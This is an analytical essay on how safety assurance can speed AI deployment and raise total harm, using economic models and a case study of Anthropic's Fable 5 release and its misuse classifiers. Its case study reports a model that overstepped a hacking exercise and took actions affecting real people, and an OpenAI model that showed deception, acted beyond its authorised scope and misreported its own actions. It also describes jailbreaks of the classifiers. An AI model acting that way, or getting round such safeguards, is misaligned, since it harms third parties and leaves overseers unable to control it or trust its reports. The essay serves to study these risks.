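# When Safety Assurance Speeds Up AI Deployment More Than It Reduces Risk

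## How safer technology can lead to more harm in total

Safety assurance is any test, safeguard, audit, certificate or rating that gives people a reason to believe a system is safe enough to use. Examples include car crash tests and the trials an AI company runs on a model before releasing it. Assurance can lower the risk of each use, either directly, as a safeguard does, or by revealing faults that the maker then repairs. It also leads people to use the technology more, adopt it sooner, or trust it with riskier work. Total harm can rise or fall, depending on how much use grows and how much the risk of each use falls.

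Advocates of AI assurance promise that it will both make systems safer and increase their use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for independent audits of the companies that build the most capable systems. As evidence that audits would improve safety, they point partly to government testers in Britain and the United States, who found problems that developers then fixed before release. Their other main argument is that credible audits would unlock "broader AI adoption", especially among organisations that lack the expertise to judge the systems themselves. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) also links assurance to adoption, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke to Fortune of "synergies" between safety work and models that businesses want to buy. These aims are compatible, since safer products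 deserve more customers, but each new customer is also exposed to whatever risk remains.

### Break-even growth

Call the total amount of use the exposure, N, and the expected harm from one unit of use the risk per use, r. Total harm is then

H = N × r.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this identity to language models, multiplying the number of queries by the measured chance that a query fails. At ten million queries, a failure rate of one in 100,000 means a hundred failures.

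Now suppose assurance cuts r by a share a and raises N by a share g. Total harm becomes N(1+g) × r(1−a), which is larger than before when (1+g)(1−a) > 1, or

g > a/(1−a).

The right-hand side is the break-even growth: the rise in exposure that exactly uses up the gain in safety.

| Cut in risk per use | Break-even growth | Use multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |
| 80% | 400% | 5 |
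| 90% | 900% | 10 |
| 99% | 9,900% | 100 |

Doubling use cancels a 50% cut in harm per use, while a 90% cut is cancelled only if use grows tenfold. Growth in use therefore cancels small safety improvements more easily than large ones, particularly in a young technology whose use might double anyway.

The formula should measure growth in use relative to what use would have been without the assurance. If use tripled but would have doubled anyway, the assurance multiplied it by only 1.5. If the assurance also halved the risk per use, total harm is 25% lower than it would otherwise have been, even though it is 50% higher than at the start.

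Risk per use, r, is also hard to pin down. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour, and stresses that it depends on the conditions of deployment as well as the model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes multiplying a model's failure rate on a test by how common the situation is in real use and by how bad each failure would be. A safeguard might halve the failure rate, but if people then trust the system enough to move it from drafting emails to advising patients, r can rise even though the test score improved. Risk per use may also depend on the amount of previous use. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that some harms build up through repeated use and feedback between deployments, so counting separate incidents would miss them.

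For a single catastrophe, where one occurrence is already too many, the useful quantity is the chance that it happens at least once. If each of n deployments independently carries a probability p, that chance is

1 − (1−p)^n.

If ten deployments each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%. With a hundred deployments at 0.2% each, it is about 18%. Each deployment is five times safer, but the total risk has nearly doubled. At 0.2% each, about fifty deployments would carry the same total risk as the original ten. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes the same observation about queries to a model, where low probabilities of a bad output compound as the number of queries grows. The deployment figures assume that failures are independent. If one hidden flaw would trigger every failure, the deployments would all fail or none would,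 and the calculation would overstate the risk.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, complicate the calculation further. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers an agent that must pass k milestones, each with probability p, to complete something dangerous, and has B attempts in total. If a failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing is roughly Bp^k. If it keeps its progress, the chance is roughly (Bp)^k/k!. If a safeguard halves p on a task with three milestones, the number of attempts must rise eightfold to cancel the safeguard's benefit when the agent has to start over, but only double when it keeps its progress.

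### More use, careless use and earlier release

The simplest way safety assurance can lead to more harm is by increasing use. Oi (1973) argued in *The Economics of Product Safety* that demand for a risky product depends on its "full price", the purchase price plus the damage the buyer expects from it. A drop in expected damage therefore raises demand, as a discount would.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) builds a similar mechanism into a model of firms that buy access to a language model. Accidents grow in proportion to use, the firms bear their cost, and lower costs lead the firms to produce more. In a simple version, suppose customers will pay at most $1.00 for a unit of service, which costs the firm 20 cents to run and 70 cents in accidents. If sales are proportional to the remaining 10 cents, we can set them at 10 units, for a total accident cost of $7. Cutting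 the accident cost to 40 cents per unit raises sales to 40 units and the total to $16. Cutting it to 10 cents raises sales to 70 units and brings the total back to $7. Accident costs per unit have then fallen by 86%, but total harm is the same as at the start, and only further improvement reduces it below that level. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as bad advice and leaves out catastrophes, and the straight-line demand curve is a simplification, but total harm can rise before it falls even if no one misjudges the risk.

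Making early aircraft safe enough to fly in increased the total number of crashes. *Notes on risk compensation* points out that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, no one would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are. Once flying was common, further safety work greatly lowered the chance of a crash per flight, and there was much less pent-up demand left. The two periods differ in restraint, which is how far the fear of harm holds use below the level people would choose if safety were no concern. Where restraint is strong, a safety gain can lead to much more use.

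Energy economists describe a similar pattern, called the rebound effect or Jevons' paradox, in which efficiency gains encourage consumption. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites Meta, whose electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the savings led to new uses.

People may also use a safer system less carefully. This is called risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after a 1975 study which concluded that drivers largely offset safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this warning to AI, where most safety measures target a component and ignore how its operators behave. A lawyer who checks every citation from an unreliable chatbot may stop checking when errors become rare, and the remaining errors then reach the court. This effect changes r itself, so the break-even formula should use the risk reduction that remains after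 users have adjusted, which can be well below the reduction measured in a laboratory.

Finally, better safeguards may make a developer willing to release a more capable system, or to release it sooner. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training from human feedback, a method for making models more reliable, may have had this effect on some AI labs, though it takes no position on the size of the effect. In such cases, comparing the same product with and without its safeguard is misleading, because the safeguard also affects which product is released. A dangerous model with good safeguards may carry a higher risk per use than the weaker model it replaced.

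### Harm displaced by the new use

New use often replaces another activity, which may have been more harmful. Suppose a million sessions with an AI system cause 10 injuries. Assurance halves the rate to 5 per million and use triples, so the system now causes 15. By the break-even test, harm has gone up. But if a quarter of the two million new sessions replaced an activity that injures 20 people per million uses, they prevented 10 injuries, for a net total of 5. The increase disappears if the new sessions prevent an average of 2.5 injuries per million.

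Regulators have not always compared a product's risk with the risk of what people would use instead. The Cato Institute's *Redistributing Risk* criticised the US Food and Drug Administration for considering two artificial sweeteners separately, several years apart, although the public clearly wanted some low-calorie sweetener and the obvious question was which carried less risk. It also gave the example of TRIS, a flame retardant that manufacturers added to children's pajamas to meet a US safety rule and that introduced a hazard of its own. Accounting for the alternative can therefore raise or lower the estimate of total harm, but the size of this correction is usually the hardest number to find because nobody records what people would have done otherwise.

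### Why assurance expands a market

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic explanation, using the example of used cars. Sellers know whether their car is good, but buyers do not. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality. At a price p, only owners of cars worth p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value that average car at 3p/4, which is less than the price. This is true at every price, so no cars are sold, even though each one is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

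On Akerlof's account, guarantees, brand names and licences exist to counteract this. A certificate does the same if buyers believe it, because the owner of a good car can then charge for its quality. Trade can go from nonexistent to brisk without any car having improved. Certification may steer buyers towards the safer models, which lowers the average risk per use, but it also brings in people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

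*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI has a lemons problem. Firms that spend heavily on safety describe themselves in much the same language as firms that do not, so buyers discount all the claims. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 27% felt they had the expertise in-house. If that diagnosis is right, distrust is suppressing a good deal of demand for AI, and trustworthy certificates would release some of it.

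Untrustworthy assurances would also speed up deployment for as long as people believed them. Assurance is credible when the confidence it creates matches a real fall in risk, and hollow when confidence rises without one. Wholly hollow assurance doesn't reduce risk, so a and the break-even growth are both zero, and any new use adds to total harm unless it displaces something worse. Most assurance will be partly hollow. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* described a project that cuts risk by much less than people believe, and likened the result to greenwashing. The AI version is safetywashing, which means presenting work or products as safety progress when they do not reduce risk. It can happen without bad faith. *Unsafe at any AUC* notes that people easily confuse better performance with better safety. For example, a system that recognises objects more reliably makes fewer mistakes,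 but it is also a better tool for surveillance.

Credible evidence of safety requires many more tests as the tolerable failure rate falls. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards an unsafe release as a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. To justify release on clean results alone, that regulator needs at least 915 tests if the harm rate in question is one in 100, 9,204 if it is one in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. Existing practice can comfortably manage the first number but not the last. Yet at a million uses, even one failure in 10,000 means a hundred failures. A test record that was adequate for a small trial can therefore become inadequate as use grows, even if the system hasn't changed and no one has been dishonest.

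### More harm is not always worse

Assurance that increases total harm can still be worthwhile, because the extra use has benefits. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) judges outcomes by what people gain from an activity, minus accident losses and the cost of prevention. By that standard, the rise in accident costs from $7 to $16 in the example above may well be an improvement, because the firms pay for the accidents and include that cost in the price, and four times as many customers find the service worth buying.

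The problem arises when people other than the users bear the harm. Shavell distinguished how carefully people do an activity from how much of it they do, and showed that the law can induce the right level of care without correcting the amount of activity. Under a negligence rule, drivers who take due care are not liable to the pedestrians they still injure. They therefore consider only their own enjoyment when deciding how far to drive, and they drive too much. Assurance that establishes only due care does not solve this problem. The victim of a fraud carried out with an AI system may never have used one, and the price its users pay does not include the harm from the fraud.

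People can also overuse a risky product when they bear the risk themselves but underestimate it. In Shavell's example, diners who underestimate the chance of food poisoning and cannot claim compensation for it eat out too often. Making restaurants pay for every illness would correct this, because meal prices would then reflect the risk whatever diners believed. Hollow safety assurance leads users to underestimate risk in the same way.

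That remedy fails where money cannot compensate for the loss. Shavell made an exception for death from food poisoning, because diners who underestimate the risk will take more of it than they would truly want under any liability rule. An irreversible catastrophe raises the same problem on a larger scale, and it also removes the chance to notice the mistake and cut back. Anyone considering a move from ten deployments with a 1% risk each to a hundred with a 0.2% risk each has to weigh the benefits of ninety more deployments against an increase of 8.6 percentage points in the chance of such a loss.

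## Claude Fable 5: safeguards that opened a restricted model to the public

In April 2026 Anthropic judged one of its models too dangerous for general release. Two months later it began selling a model of the same class to the public, saying that new safeguards made this possible. Developers seldom link a release to a safety measure so openly, so there is little doubt that assurance increased exposure in this case. Its effect on total harm is much harder to determine.

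### From fifty organisations to everyone

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, described Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their code before attackers had similar tools. It did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public. It hoped to let all its customers use models of that class eventually, but first it needed safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", which it planned to test on a less dangerous model.

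On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing, which had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). General release still required highly robust safeguards, which Anthropic and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop".

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public one week later, on 9 June. It wrote that it had been improving its safeguards for months and that they were "now robust enough for a general release". The Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. A spokesperson told Semafor that the two differed in "what our safeguards will allow", not in what the model could do. Anthropic did not explain in either June announcement how its judgement changed in seven days. Outside testers had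 been attacking the safeguards for weeks by then, so the earlier post may have described safeguards that existed but had not yet passed testing.

The public had Fable 5 for three days. On 12 June, after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass its safeguards, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. It then trained a new classifier which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce". Anthropic also promised to give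 the government more early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before broad release.

By 6 October Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to qualifying security professionals through a programme with three tiers of access, and in November it introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

### What the safeguards do, and the evidence for them

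The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. If one detects a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers), Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, replies instead of Fable 5, and the user knows about the switch. A dangerous request that the classifiers catch is about as dangerous as it was the day before the launch, when Opus 4.8 was the best Anthropic model the public could buy, but a request they miss goes to Fable 5, which has the abilities of Mythos.

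Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. It made this safety margin wider than in any earlier launch. In the month before release, it doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams. Most questions about biology and chemistry go to Opus 4.8, whatever their purpose. Even so, Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers trigger in under 5% of sessions on average.

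That percentage measures inconvenience. Suppose that attackers account for 100 of every million sessions, and that the classifiers flag all 100 plus 49,900 harmless ones. The fallback rate is 5%. If the classifiers missed half of the attackers' sessions, the rate would be 4.995%. The share of harmful requests that get through would help to estimate risk per use, but nobody has published it for real attackers.

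Outsiders' attempts to break the safeguards provide better evidence. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults, ran for over 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden abilities. One outside partner tried harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5 complied with none of them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief initial testing window. Testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

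A thousand hours of testing without a universal jailbreak doesn't rule out a low rate of success. If skilled testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, that result excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 330 hours. If the true rate were one per 10,000 hours, the bounty would have had a 90% chance of finding nothing, but attackers who spent 50,000 hours between them would find five on average. Attackers might be less skilled than the bounty hunters or give up sooner, but one success is enough, since people can share a technique and reuse it until somebody notices.

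Anthropic accepts most of this. It thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. To help with this, it now keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Its case for safety therefore depends on noticing failures quickly as well as blocking requests, and its record on noticing them is mixed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security-minded reading of the company's assessment of its own models, highlights a gap in the chemical and biological classifiers that lasted eleven months before Anthropic found it.

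### Risk per session and the growth in use

Whether the safeguards lowered the risk of a Claude session depends on the baseline. Compared with the same model without safeguards, the risk must have fallen a great deal, because in Anthropic's tests the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. But Anthropic never offered the public Mythos without safeguards. People who upgraded on 9 June had been using Opus 4.8 or a rival product, and Anthropic does not claim that Fable is less risky than those. In its June statement, it said the safeguards made Fable's risks "comparable to" those of models already on the market. If that is right, risk per use stayed roughly level and break-even growth was close to zero.

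A third comparison is with the Glasswing partners, who used the model without cyber safeguards. A bank scanning its own code is not planning an attack, so misuse per session may well have been less likely among these vetted users with no classifiers than among the public with excellent ones. By extending access from the partners to the public, Anthropic may have raised both risk per use and exposure, even though the safeguards worked.

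The only public figure for exposure is Anthropic's 12 June reference to a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Since Fable 5 had launched only three days earlier, this probably means people who could have used it. Anthropic has published no count of Fable 5's users or sessions over time. If each of the 200 or so Glasswing organisations had 10,000 people using Mythos, which is probably generous, and 200 million people then gained access to Fable, exposure would have grown a hundredfold. The safeguards would then have needed to cut risk per use by 99% to keep total harm from rising, and by more if the vetted users were unusually safe.

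Not all of that growth is due to assurance. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments developers use to meter text), against $25 for Mythos Preview, and a 60% price cut would attract customers to any product. Limited computing capacity held use down. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions only until 22 June, and to charge extra after that until it had enough capacity. Many sessions must also have replaced sessions with Opus 4.8, so they were upgrades of existing use.

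The record of misuse since the release is encouraging but limited. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and attempts at biological misuse. All but one used older or smaller Claude models, and the exception involved illicit distillation. But Fable 5 was on public sale for only about two months of that period. The report also covers only the most notable cases that Anthropic detected, so it gives no rate of misuse per session and would not include an attacker who got past both the classifiers and the monitoring. The August risk report does not fill the gap. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on it, the report analyses misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but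 not cyber misuse, the danger that had kept Mythos from the public.

### Would the model have stayed restricted?

Anthropic argued against the export controls on the grounds that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. It gave the tasks in the Amazon report to other models and found that many less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic is now drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of the scale's four criteria is how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily people can obtain it.

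This is a good argument about a minor bypass, but not about a universal one. The company described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. Anyone who removed those safeguards entirely would have capabilities they could not buy elsewhere.

Anthropic would probably have delayed the release if the safeguards had failed their tests. It had stated this condition in advance and had turned away paying customers for two months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei counts the delay of Mythos among the company's commercially costly decisions in favour of safety. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* treated the safeguards as the difference between the model offered to a handful of organisations and the one released to the public less than three months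 later.

It is less likely that the restriction would have lasted for years. Anthropic had already quadrupled the number of partners by early June, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It also expected many rivals to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If its own safeguards had fallen short, Anthropic would most likely have kept adding vetted users, then faced strong pressure to release something once a competitor did. If the forecast was about right, the safeguards brought public access forward to June 2026 from between December 2026 and June 2027, and the harm attributable to them is the harm done in that interval.

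The interval may be longer than the forecast suggests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also pressed OpenAI, asking it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. If officials were prepared to hold back each company in turn, no American rival would have been free to fill the gap left by a restricted Mythos.

Those months matter because software owners were using them to fix flaws. By Anthropic's account, the model could find flaws faster than people could check, disclose and patch them. Each month of restricted access left fewer flaws for an attacker with a jailbroken model to exploit. General release did little to speed up the repairs, because the classifiers also block much legitimate security work, and defenders still have to apply for access to the model's full abilities.

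Once an equally capable model without safeguards is available, attackers will presumably choose it because it is easier to misuse. Careful safeguards on Fable 5 would then prevent little misuse, and its remaining weaknesses would add little to it. The release probably created most of its extra risk in its first months, when no comparable model was available.

### Misalignment and METR's review

The classifiers protect against users with bad intentions. They were not designed for misalignment, where a model acts against the wishes of its developer or user. Anthropic dealt with misalignment separately, and its automated assessment before release rated Mythos 5's misaligned behaviour as low and similar to Opus 4.8's.

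On 4 August AISI reported on a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers had given it internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards that Fable 5 carries, so the 21% failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary sessions. Even so, the model had passed its alignment assessment, and this behaviour, which had real victims, came to light after release.

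In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that judgement in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on the internal version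 of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

This affects how long the assurance lasts, though not whether a criminal could get past Fable 5's classifiers. A low risk rating that depends on limited capability has to be justified again for each stronger model. Before the June release, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities, though the results looked like a continuation of the existing trend. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research by mid-July, but still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

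### A release that testing stopped

OpenAI, by contrast, confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company had planned to launch the model that October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, where it would carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions, according to Kanchwala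 (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

The effect of testing is simpler to assess for GPT-6.1 Astra than for Fable 5. The public was not exposed to Astra, and customers kept using a model that had done better on both tests, though they went without a more capable assistant for a while. Testing lowered total harm because a bad result changed the decision. The same thing happened in April, when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its assessment of the model.

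The faults differed in how easily a safeguard could contain them. Anthropic worried mainly about what certain users might ask Mythos to do, so it could send those requests to a weaker model and sell access to Mythos for the rest. The OpenAI model's tendency to overstep instructions and misreport the results could surface in the middle of any long task, however innocent the request. OpenAI therefore had no obvious category of requests to divert and had to hold back the whole model. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

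## Why a developer may answer better safety with riskier releases

Anthropic sold a Mythos-class model to the public once it judged its safeguards strong enough. A company that reasons this way can make a catastrophe more likely than it was before the safety work, even if it understands the risk perfectly. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, explained how in *Notes on risk compensation*, a 12 May 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

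### A single lab with no rivals

In Trammell's model, people outside an AI lab do some amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is, how widely it deploys it, or both. The system either causes an existential catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S). This is 100% if the lab deploys nothing, and it falls as C rises, but more slowly when S is large.

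If everyone survives, the outcome is worth C + k to the lab. Catastrophe counts as zero, so k is the value the lab places on life without AI compared with catastrophe, and it is presumably positive for most people. The lab therefore maximises

e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

A small increase in C raises the value of surviving by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of surviving by a proportion 1/S. The lab stops where the two are equal, at

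C = S − k.

If S is less than k, the lab deploys nothing. Above that point, substituting the lab's choice into the survival formula gives

e^(−(1 − k/S)),

which falls as S rises, so more safety work makes catastrophe more likely.

When k = 1 and S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and the chance of survival is 61%. If S doubled to 4 and the lab kept C at 1, survival would rise to 78%. Instead, the lab raises C to 3, and survival drops to 47%. When S doubles, the lab doubles C + k from 2 to 4, and since k is fixed, C has to triple. If k were zero, C would only double, and survival would stay at 37% however much safety work anyone did. Safety work would reduce the danger only if the lab thought life without AI was worse than the catastrophe.

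The lab is better off by its own standards, because its expected value rises from 1.21 to 1.89, but other people may be worse off. For someone who gains as much from AI as the lab does but values life without it at 10, expected value falls from 6.7 to 6.1. The lab is choosing a level of risk for people who would have chosen a lower one.

Assurance that raises the lab's confidence without improving safety makes the outcome worse. If the lab believes S is 4 when it is actually 2, the lab chooses C = 3, and the chance of survival is 22%.

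The size of these effects depends on the survival formula. With a different formula that Trammell tried in the comments on his post, 1 − C²/S, survival stays at two-thirds for any value of S when k = 0. When k is positive, survival falls from 100% towards two-thirds as safety work increases, so safety work still reduces survival, but by less than under the original formula. The model also assumes that the lab responds at once, whereas in practice there is a lag during which the risk is lower. Trammell expects compensation to be only partial in most fields, because safety efforts usually do some good when their effects are measured.

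### Why a limit on capability reverses the result

So far the lab can always gain by raising C. Suppose instead that it gains nothing from raising C above 1, perhaps because customers have no use for more or because more would cost too much.

| Safety work, S | Lab's choice of C without a cap | Survival without a cap | Survival with C capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
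| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |
| 100 | 99 | 37% | 99% |

With the cap, the lab is already doing everything it wants to do when S reaches 2, so all of the benefit of further safety work goes into survival. In general, safety work above k lowers survival until S equals the cap plus k, and then raises it. A higher cap delays this turning point and makes survival there lower. Trammell doubts that the switch would be so abrupt in reality, and expects a little compensation even near the cap.

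The gap between C and its cap measures restraint. Trammell gives the example of heroin, which far fewer people use than alcohol, largely because it is so dangerous. He thinks that if heroin became exactly as safe as alcohol, more people might eventually use it than drink, and it would then kill more people than alcohol does. Airline passengers, by contrast, would gain little from more reckless flying. He suspects that the same difference explains why compensation seems especially strong in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can win a race. We should therefore expect compensation to be strong only where restraint is strong, and we can test this against experience.

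The developer's response also depends on which systems the safety work helps. In the formula, raising S from 2 to 4 improves survival from 61% to 78% at C = 1, but more than doubles it at C = 3, from 22% to 47%. Safety work of this kind reduces the added risk of choosing a more capable system. If the same effort had made only the modest system safer, the lab would have had no reason to release a more capable one.

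### How competition uses up a safety gain

Rivals give a developer another reason to convert safety into performance. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of a model in which companies compete to build a risky technology. The research group Modeling Cooperation, which helped build it, introduced it with a puzzle. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and every company learns the method, yet several years later the systems on the market are as risky as ever.

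The model starts with a curve showing the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A safety discovery shifts this curve, so a company that keeps its performance the same becomes safer. But the company can also increase performance at the same risk, and a rival may overtake it if it doesn't. Each company therefore moves along the new curve towards higher performance, and this competition can cancel the whole safety gain.

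This compensation stops at what the group calls the performance boundary, where extra performance is too expensive to be worth pursuing. A company that cares little about safety is probably there already, so any safety improvement makes its systems less risky. A fairly cautious company operates well short of the boundary and can respond to better safety by pursuing more performance. Small safety improvements may therefore not reduce risk among cautious companies until the cost of alignment falls far enough to bring them to the boundary. The model leaves out the possibility that safety discoveries also push the boundary outwards, which would allow some further compensation.

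Modeling Cooperation considers it "highly unlikely" in practice that a safety improvement would raise total risk. In the model, that happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Trammell models a single lab with no race, but his survival formula also assumes that safety works at every level of performance, since S protects powerful systems as well as weak ones. Much of the disagreement about whether riskier releases can more than cancel a safety improvement therefore depends on how well safety methods transfer to stronger systems. A filter that developers tune to one model may fail on its successor, while a general training method might still work.

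Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied a related question, which is whether cheaper computing power makes a race safer. Each developer divides its computing between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that harms all of them. If a developer multiplies both by c, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of

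c^(α − θβ).

α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more computing, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If α and β are both 0.5 and the developer quadruples its computing for both safety and performance, the odds of avoiding disaster improve by 41% when θ is 0.5 but halve when θ is 2. Cheaper computing therefore makes identical rivals less safe when θ is greater than α/β. According to the paper, there is far less research on how safety scales with computing than on how performance does, so nobody can yet say with confidence which case applies.

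A large enough subsidy to a single developer let it get far ahead of its rivals and spend heavily on safety, which brought the chance of disaster close to zero. A small subsidy could make disaster more likely, and subsidising a developer only somewhat more cautious than the others often did.

### A safety rule that lowers safety

A safety requirement on one company can also lead another to do less about safety. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, say for use in hospitals. Each can pay to make the system safer. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue.

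In the paper's worked example, the finished product has a safety level of 0.5 when there are no rules. If the companies split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. Suppose a regulator then sets a minimum of 0.49 that applies only to the specialist. The general-purpose developer can stop spending on safety altogether, because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist still makes a tiny profit by complying, so it meets the minimum but does not exceed it, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this way, and a minimum of 0.38 would reduce it by almost a quarter.

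Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of this simple game where the two companies share revenue, some weak minimum backfires. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire, but a regulator who wants to avoid burdening small companies could well choose a standard that most products already meet.

Rules on both companies prevent the general-purpose developer from leaving the work to the specialist. In the same example, a minimum safety level of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product doubles safety and, with an equal split, raises each company's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without the rules, both companies would have liked to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do its part. The model assumes that safety raises revenue and leaves out how much people use the product, so it shows only that risk per use can rise. If the specialist's certificate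 also attracted customers, total harm would rise because each use would be riskier and people would use the product more.

### The climber and the chalk

In each of these models, a company chooses to take more risk or to spend less on safety. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures can do harm without any such decision, simply by postponing failure until AI is more powerful. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her falling eventually, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. The paper, which *Philosophical Studies* published in 2025, has four premises:

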